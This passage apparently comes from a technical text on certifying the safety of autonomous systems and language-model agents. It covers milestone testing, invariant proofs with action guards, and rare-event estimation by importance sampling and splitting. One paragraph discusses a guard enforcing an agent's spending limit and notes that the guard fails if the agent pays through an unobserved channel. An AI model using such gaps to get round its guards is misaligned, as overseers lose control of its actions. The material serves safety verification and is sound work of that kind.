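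The same 40 failures thus support claims that differ by a factor of about 17. The gap grows with the number of attempts, and no finite record is enough to certify an unlimited number of them. To certify a risk of at most 0.0001 over a million attempts, a tester needs about 1,200 failures if the model always has to start over, but about 16 million if it keeps its progress.

These calculations also require that the chance of success in deployment never exceed the probability measured in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show with a small example that a limit on the average chance is not enough. Suppose a model has two attempts at a task with two milestones and keeps its progress between attempts. A hidden variable is either on, with probability r, or off for the entire task. Every attempt succeeds if it is on and fails if it is off.

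A tester who starts each attempt afresh observes a success rate of r at each milestone. The model completes the task with probability r, rather than the r² expected if the attempts were independent, because the first success occurs only when the variable is on, and the second is then certain. For r = 0.1, the risk is 0.10 instead of 0.01. In the example with four milestones and p = 0.088, a shared cause of this kind would raise the risk for four attempts from 0.00006 to 0.088.

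The hidden variable could be a particular wording of the instructions or a piece of information that the model finds in only some environments. Testing each milestone separately does not detect it, because each test starts afresh. Without a condition that excludes such variables, dividing the task into milestones gives no better guarantee than testing complete runs. The certificate can also fail if the model improves with practice, finds a route around a milestone, or reaches states that differ from those prepared for the tests.

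### Exhaustive exploration and inductive proofs

Proving an invariant requires an argument that covers all reachable states. One method is exhaustive exploration, in which a program such as COOL-MC builds every state that the policy can reach. If none of them violates the condition, the invariant holds for the model. The result depends on which transitions are possible but not on how likely they are, so a transition with probability 10⁻¹² counts as much as one with probability 0.9.

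In the delivery vehicle model, the search immediately finds a violation. "Crashed" can follow "driving" at either speed, so no policy that ever drives can satisfy "G ¬crashed". Language models have the same problem because plain sampling gives every next token a positive probability, so the model can in principle produce any text, including a dangerous command. Guaranteeing an invariant for such an agent usually requires a separate program that blocks forbidden actions.

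An inductive proof can cover infinitely many states. It has three parts:

1. Every initial state belongs to a set R.
2. Every possible step from a state in R leads to another state in R.
3. No state in R violates the safety condition.

By induction, the system remains in R forever.

Suppose a vehicle is d cells away from a wall and moves v cells per step. In each step it can increase its speed by 1, keep its speed, or brake, which reduces its speed by 1 unless it is standing still. It then moves forward at the new speed. The safety condition is d ≥ 0.

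The set of all states with d ≥ 0 does not work as R. At speed 4 and distance 5, the vehicle has not hit anything, but even full braking takes it another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells. The proof needs a stronger condition that leaves room to stop:

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

The right-hand side is the distance the vehicle covers while braking from speed v. A small program, or guard, checks the network's choice before each step. If the choice would lead to a state that violates the stronger condition, the guard brakes instead. To complete the proof, we only have to show that braking is always acceptable. From a moving state in R, it leads to speed v − 1 and distance d − (v − 1), which is at least

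v(v − 1)/2 − (v − 1) = (v − 1)(v − 2)/2.

This is what the condition requires at speed v − 1. A stationary vehicle stays where it is. So if the vehicle starts in R, it never hits the wall.

The proof covers every starting distance, any number of steps and any network, because it depends only on the guard and the brakes. But if braking can fail with even a tiny probability, the second part of the proof is false, and a long series of failures would take the vehicle into the wall.

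### Proofs when part of the state is hidden

The guard above uses the exact distance. Suppose instead that its sensor can be wrong by up to 2 cells in either direction. At speed 4, a reading of 6 seems to leave just enough room to stop. If the true distance is 4, full braking takes the vehicle to distance 1 and then into the wall. The old proof no longer applies because the guard checks the condition for the reading, not for the true state.

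The guard can solve this by storing a lower limit L on the distance. After moving v′ cells in a step, it calculates two new limits and keeps the larger:

L′ = max(L − v′, new reading − 2).

Both values are at or below the true distance, so L′ is as well. The guard now requires L ≥ v(v − 1)/2 and brakes whenever another action would violate this. The previous proof still holds with L in place of d, and since the true distance is never less than L, the vehicle cannot hit the wall. However, it may have to brake up to 4 cells earlier than necessary, because a reading can be 2 cells too low before the guard subtracts another 2.

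In general, the guard has to track every state compatible with its observations and choose an action that is safe in all of them, however unlikely some of them are. A 0.01% probability of ice restricts the guard as much as a 99% probability, because the invariant has to hold if there is ice. With 20 possible hidden conditions, the guard might have to consider about a million combinations. If no action is safe in all the remaining states, the guard can no longer guarantee the invariant. For example, if one hidden condition is a complete brake failure, a vehicle moving toward the wall has no guaranteed way to avoid it.

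The same issue arises for a language-model agent with a budget of 100 euros. A guard that blocks any payment taking the total above 100 enforces the limit, whatever the model does. But if payments take a day to appear in the account and the guard checks only the account, it will approve two payments of 60 euros on the same day. Adding pending payments to the total makes the limit provable again, as long as the agent cannot pay through a channel the guard does not observe.

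If a single fixed policy has finite memory, an analyst with a complete model can explore the combined chain of environment and memory instead of these sets of possible states.

Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its environment, and that this description may differ from the real system. In 2011 they added that nobody was systematically recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

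The proof in the wall example depends on the sensor error never exceeding 2 cells. If the sensor is a camera with a neural network, this limit may come from testing. Suppose the error stays within 2 cells in 10,000 independent test images. The 95% upper bound on the probability of a larger error is then 0.0003 per image, or 0.26 over a trip of 1,000 images. The proof still shows that the vehicle can hit the wall only after a sensor error of more than 2 cells, but the tests do not show that such an error is impossible.

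## Estimating the probability of rare violations

A thousand runs without a crash show, at 95% confidence, only that the crash probability is below 0.003. To estimate a much smaller probability, a tester needs runs in which the violation occurs, but plain sampling produces few of them. With n runs and a small violation probability p, the relative standard error (the standard error divided by p) is about 1/√(np). Reducing it to 10% therefore takes about 100/p runs, which would produce about 100 violations on average.

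Estimating the delivery vehicle's violation probability of 0.00249 takes about 40,000 runs. A probability of one in a million takes 100 million runs, or about three years at one second per run. A probability of one in a billion takes 10¹¹ runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the same number for rare outputs of language models.

### Importance sampling

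In importance sampling, the tester makes violations common in the simulation and corrects for this afterward. The runs come from a different distribution, called the proposal. Each run τ gets a weight w(τ), which is its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. If Xᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(τᵢ)·Xᵢ.

These are the same weights that earlier converted test results from one town to another.

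Suppose a vehicle crashes only if three braking commands in a row are lost, each with probability 0.01. The crash probability is 0.01³, or one in a million. The tester changes the simulator to lose each command with probability 0.5, so one run in eight ends in a crash on average. To correct for this change, each crash is given a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008. If 125 of 1,000 runs end in a crash, the estimate is 0.125 × 0.000008 = 0.000001, with a relative standard error of 8.4%. Plain sampling would need about 143 million runs to achieve the same relative error.

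If the simulator lost every command, every run would crash with a weight of 0.000001, and the error would be zero. In general, the ideal proposal produces only violations, with the same relative probabilities as in the original system, and every weight equals p. Building it requires knowing p and every way a violation can happen, so in practice a program has to approximate it.

The cross-entropy method is a common way to choose the proposal distribution for importance sampling. It samples runs, shifts the proposal toward those that violated the property or came closest to doing so, and repeats. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) used it to test small language models on math problems with interchangeable names and numbers. Errors were highly concentrated. For example, about 82% of one model's errors on a problem about juggling balls occurred when a particular fraction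 was 2/7. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model queries than plain sampling for the same precision.

However, the search needs some errors to start from, because the proposal doesn't change if a batch contains none. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few observed errors. The error rates they estimated precisely were between about 0.1% and 0.01%, which is higher than the 0.001% that "five nines" refers to.

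### Importance splitting

Importance splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and copies promising runs instead. The tester defines a series of levels that a run must pass on its way to a violation, such as ever smaller distances to an obstacle. The probability of a violation is then a product:

p = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(violation | last level).

The program starts 1,000 runs and saves the state of each one that reaches level 1. It then starts 1,000 new runs from these saved states, records how many reach level 2, and so on. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) calls this variant Fixed Effort. Another variant, RESTART, splits a run into copies as it reaches higher levels and merges the copies if they fall back below a level.

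Suppose there are six levels, the last of which is the violation, and each has probability 0.1. The violation probability is one in a million. With 1,000 runs per level, the relative variance at each level is 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. If the levels are independent, the relative variances approximately add up, so the relative standard error of the product is

√(6 × 0.009) = 0.23.

Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to reach the same 23% error, compared with 6,000 partial runs here. This calculation is idealized because, in practice, many runs at a level descend from the same few saved states and resemble each other, which increases the error.

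The choice of levels strongly affects the error of the estimate. With only two levels, each with probability 0.001, and 3,000 runs per level, the relative error would be 82%. According to *Model Checking as Control* (2015), the variance is lowest when all levels have about the same probability.

The simulator must also be able to save and restore a run's complete state. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) therefore restarts simulations from combined states of the model and the property, so that each copy keeps track of which parts of the property the run has already met. If the policy has memory, the simulator must copy that too.

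### Missed violation regions

Both methods can give a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose violations occur in two separate sets of similar runs, A and B, with probabilities 0.000001 and 0.000009. The proposal produces runs from A half of the time, each with weight 0.000002, and almost never produces runs from B. After 10,000 runs, the estimate is 0.000001 with a measured relative error of 1%, although the true probability is ten times as high.

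Importance sampling is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every possible violation, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the proposal produces region B with probability 10⁻⁹, so that each such run has a weight of 9,000. About one in 100,000 experiments of 10,000 runs each would contain such a run, and its estimate would jump to 0.9. The estimates are correct on average, but almost all of them are ten times too low. Plain sampling would probably find no violations in 10,000 runs, but its upper bound of 0.0003 would be valid.

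The usual diagnostics don't help, because they use only the observed weights. One of them, the effective sample size (Σw)² / Σw², falls when a few runs have much larger weights than the rest. In the example, all observed violations have the same weight, so their effective sample size is as high as possible, equal to the number of observed violations. Yang and colleagues use this measure to adjust their method, but point out that it can remain high when the proposal misses whole groups of violations.

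Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that even in one dimension, importance sampling can miss most of the violation probability without showing a large measured error. In their example, a disturbance X has a standard normal distribution, and a violation occurs if X is at least γ or at most −kγ, for some k between 0 and 3. Samples are drawn from a proposal, a normal distribution centered on γ. For γ = 4 and k = 0.9, the upper region has probability 0.000032 and the lower one 0.000159. The proposal reaches the lower region only about once in 70 trillion samples, so the estimate is about one sixth of the true probability. They showed that as violations become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the measured error very probably stays moderate.

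Another test of the common methods used a two-dimensional problem with two violation regions and probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one region, and its estimates were about 50% too low even though its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Adaptive splitting, which sets its levels during the simulation, gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well with a mixture of two normal distributions, but choosing two requires knowing the number of regions.

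### Upper bounds that allow for missed regions

One safeguard is a defensive mixture, in which the program draws a share α of the runs from the proposal and the rest from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this limit to derive an upper bound on p that holds with confidence 1 − β for any finite number of runs:

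p̂ + √(2V·ln(2/β)/n) + 7·ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)(1 − α)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted scores, to which the Clopper-Pearson interval does not apply.

The bound still holds if the proposal misses a region, but it is very loose. With α = 0.5, 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, its last term alone is 0.0017. In the example with regions A and B, that is about 170 times the true probability and larger than the bound of 0.0003 from plain sampling.

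A better formula could lower the bound only to a limited extent, because any proposal distribution that makes some runs more likely makes others less likely, and violations might lie among the less likely runs. If such a violation region has probability 0.00001, ruling it out takes at least 300,000 runs, as many as with plain sampling. Importance sampling can therefore support a much lower bound only if the tester knows something about where violations can occur.

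Dietrich and colleagues' experiments showed a modest gain. For a simulated quadrotor with a violation probability of about 0.0137, a million runs gave an upper bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for plain sampling.

Arief and colleagues do make an assumption about where violations occur. They assume that if a combination of disturbances causes a violation, so does every combination that is at least as extreme in every respect. Their method has four steps:

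1. A standard method such as cross-entropy generates runs, which the program labels as safe or violating.
2. By the assumption, anything less extreme than a safe run is also safe. The program treats everything else as a possible violation.
3. A neural network learns a simpler region that still contains all the possible violations.
4. The program finds the most likely points of this region and samples from a mixture of normal distributions centered on them.

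The result is an estimate for a region that is too large, so apart from sampling error it is an upper bound on p. In the two-dimensional problem, the bounds always held, even though the first step used the version of cross-entropy that had missed a region. In a simulation of one car following another, an estimated 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds, would be enough to check whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸. Plain sampling would take 3.7 months.

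The assumption fails if disturbances can cancel each other out. For example, a strong gust from the left might push a drone into a wall unless an equally strong gust from the right follows. Arief and colleagues say that even their driving task only comes close to meeting the assumption, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it.

### Proposals that depend on the state

A proposal that treats every step alike is often too crude for long runs. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) noted that such proposals are easier to handle but may not work well. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a neural network to choose each step's disturbance distribution based on the current state. So that the network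 can learn before it finds any violations, they replace the binary distinction between safe and violating runs with a smooth function that gives a near miss more weight than a completely safe run.

They tested the method on four systems. The table gives the absolute error as a percentage of the true probability, averaged over ten trials of 50,000 runs each.

| System | Probability of a violation | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent |
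|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0.000020 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 0.000059 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.000022 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 0.000066 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

For the pendulum, plain sampling would need about nine million runs to match the 6% error. The "true" probabilities come from ten million plain runs, which for the pendulum contained only about 196 violations. The pendulum's reference value therefore has a relative standard error of about 7%, so the method may be more or less accurate than the table suggests.

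The pendulum is also a real example of a missed region. It can fall left or right, but the cross-entropy method found only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, and they varied so little between trials (a spread of 5 percentage points) that repeating the experiment would not have revealed the problem. The state-dependent proposal found both directions, but it is not guaranteed to find every region in a new system. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, address this risk by training several proposals together and penalizing them for being too similar.

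For a language model, the random choices in a run are the tokens, and a run's weight is a product with one factor per token, so small differences in token probability compound. If the proposal makes each of 50 tokens 10% less likely than the original model does, the weight is 1/0.9⁵⁰, or about 194. Yang and colleagues use a slightly altered copy of the model as the proposal, trained to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

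The tests covered more than 300 events on two small models, most of them the appearance of a particular token in the output. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. When each estimate used 128 samples from the smaller model, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That may be accurate enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to check compliance with a precise limit.

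### Bayesian safety validation

If each simulation is expensive and only a few conditions vary, the tester can fit a statistical model to the results and let it choose the next tests. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use a Gaussian process, which predicts the chance of a violation at every untested point and how uncertain that prediction is. In each round, the program picks three new tests:

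- one where the prediction is most uncertain,
- one on the predicted boundary between safe and violating conditions, and
- one inside the predicted violation region.

The first two choices also favor conditions that are likely in operation, though this preference fades over time. The third is a random draw weighted by how likely the conditions are.

One evaluation of the method used a neural network that detects runways in images from a flight simulator. The tests varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The estimated probability that the network would miss the runway was 0.0058. At that rate, plain sampling would have found about 6 misses in 999 tests, whereas the method found 571.

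This estimate comes from evaluating the fitted model on a fine grid of conditions, so it is only as accurate as that model. Moss and colleagues compared three kinds of test, which explore uncertain points, refine boundaries, or sample predicted violations, on an artificial problem with two separate violation regions. After 90 tests, the estimate was off by 94% with boundary refinement alone, 22% with sampling of predicted violations alone, and 4% with all three. Exploring uncertain points alone did nearly as well as the combination. Exploration is thus the main protection against missing a region, but it works only if there are few enough conditions to cover (the runway study had two).

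### Combining results from short scenarios

Reusing simulations can also reduce the number needed. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a neural driving policy separately on straight roads, curves, intersections and roundabouts, then combines the results into estimates for longer routes. This method resembles the earlier analysis of bright and dark taxiways, but it uses sampled runs instead of a probabilistic model.

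A car leaving a curve enters the next intersection at a different speed and angle than in the separate intersection tests. The program therefore weights each intersection run by how likely its starting state is at the end of a curve, divided by how likely it was in the separate tests. It estimates both densities from the simulated states. It also records how far each run has progressed toward meeting or violating the property, so that it can detect violations that build up over several segments.

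Pomalapally and colleagues compared the method with direct simulation for seven routes and four properties, using 1,000 runs of each route and 1,000 of each segment. In 27 of the 28 cases, the two estimates differed by at most about 0.08. In the remaining case, the probability of sustained hard steering was 0.43 instead of 0.31. Eight of the differences exceeded 0.044, which would be unusual for two ordinary estimates from 1,000 runs each, so the method probably has some systematic error.

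With 15 minutes of simulation for each estimate, the method produced 14.6 times as many runs as direct simulation. The average deviation fell from 0.039 to 0.029, but each method's deviation was measured from its own result in the larger experiment, so it does not include systematic errors. When both methods had the same total computing time, the deviations were 0.038 and 0.039. The advantage therefore comes from reusing the same segments for many routes, so a tester interested in a single route gains little.

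The safety properties in this study failed in at least 2% of runs, so none of the violations was rare. An error of 0.08 would make an estimate of one in a million meaningless. The method also requires that the end states of one segment overlap with the starting states of the next, and that the policy act only on the current state.

### Hidden disturbances and misleading levels

Importance sampling and splitting also work for policies that observe only part of the state, but the tester needs access to the part that the policy cannot see. To study the delivery vehicle on ice, a tester can raise the share of icy runs from 2% to 50% without giving the vehicle any information about the ice. An icy run then has weight 0.02/0.50 = 0.04, and a dry run has weight 0.98/0.50 = 1.96.

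To apply importance sampling to a hidden road condition, the tester needs to be able to set the condition and know its true frequency. If the simulator draws the condition internally, the tester cannot make it more common. For example, if a crash requires a hidden fault that the simulator draws with probability 0.000001, crashes will occur in at most one in a million runs on average, even with a perfect proposal distribution for all the other disturbances.

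Delecki and colleagues had the necessary control over their simulators. In the F-16 task, the disturbances were errors in the measured orientation and rotation of the aircraft. The trained proposal increased the error in the roll angle when the controller was about to pull up, which delayed the maneuver. Computing the weights requires only the probability of each disturbance under the original distribution and under the proposal, because all other factors cancel. The proposal, however, uses the state of the environment. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that testers cannot use such methods if the environment is also a black box.

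A tester with less control can still vary the starting conditions. Moss and colleagues chose only the starting position in a POMDP where an agent has to work out its position from noisy readings, and left the noise random. About 9% of their runs ended in a rare type of failure, compared with 0.041% in plain sampling.

In importance splitting, hidden state can make the levels misleading. Suppose the levels are based on the distance to an obstacle as measured by the vehicle's sensor. The vehicle hits the obstacle with probability 0.000001 because it brakes too late, and with probability 0.000009 because the sensor fails to detect the obstacle. In the second case, the measured distance never shrinks, so the run stays at the lowest level until the collision and the program never copies it. With probability 0.99, 1,000 runs from the start include no collision of this kind. The estimate is then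 about 0.000001, a tenth of the true value, even though the program would count such a collision correctly if it occurred.

*Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) describes a similar problem with time. Earlier methods for automatically constructing levels ignored the values of timers in the model, which made them ineffective when a violation was rare because of unlikely timing. The solution was to include these values. Similarly, a tester with a simulator can calculate the levels from the true distance, regardless of the vehicle's sensor reading.

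The levels should also account for the policy's memory. On ice, the vehicle that drives slowly after its first wheel slip has a crash probability of 0.034 before the slip and 0.01 afterward. Levels that ignore this memory do not bias the estimate, but the program makes as many copies of the safer runs as of those that are more than three times as dangerous.
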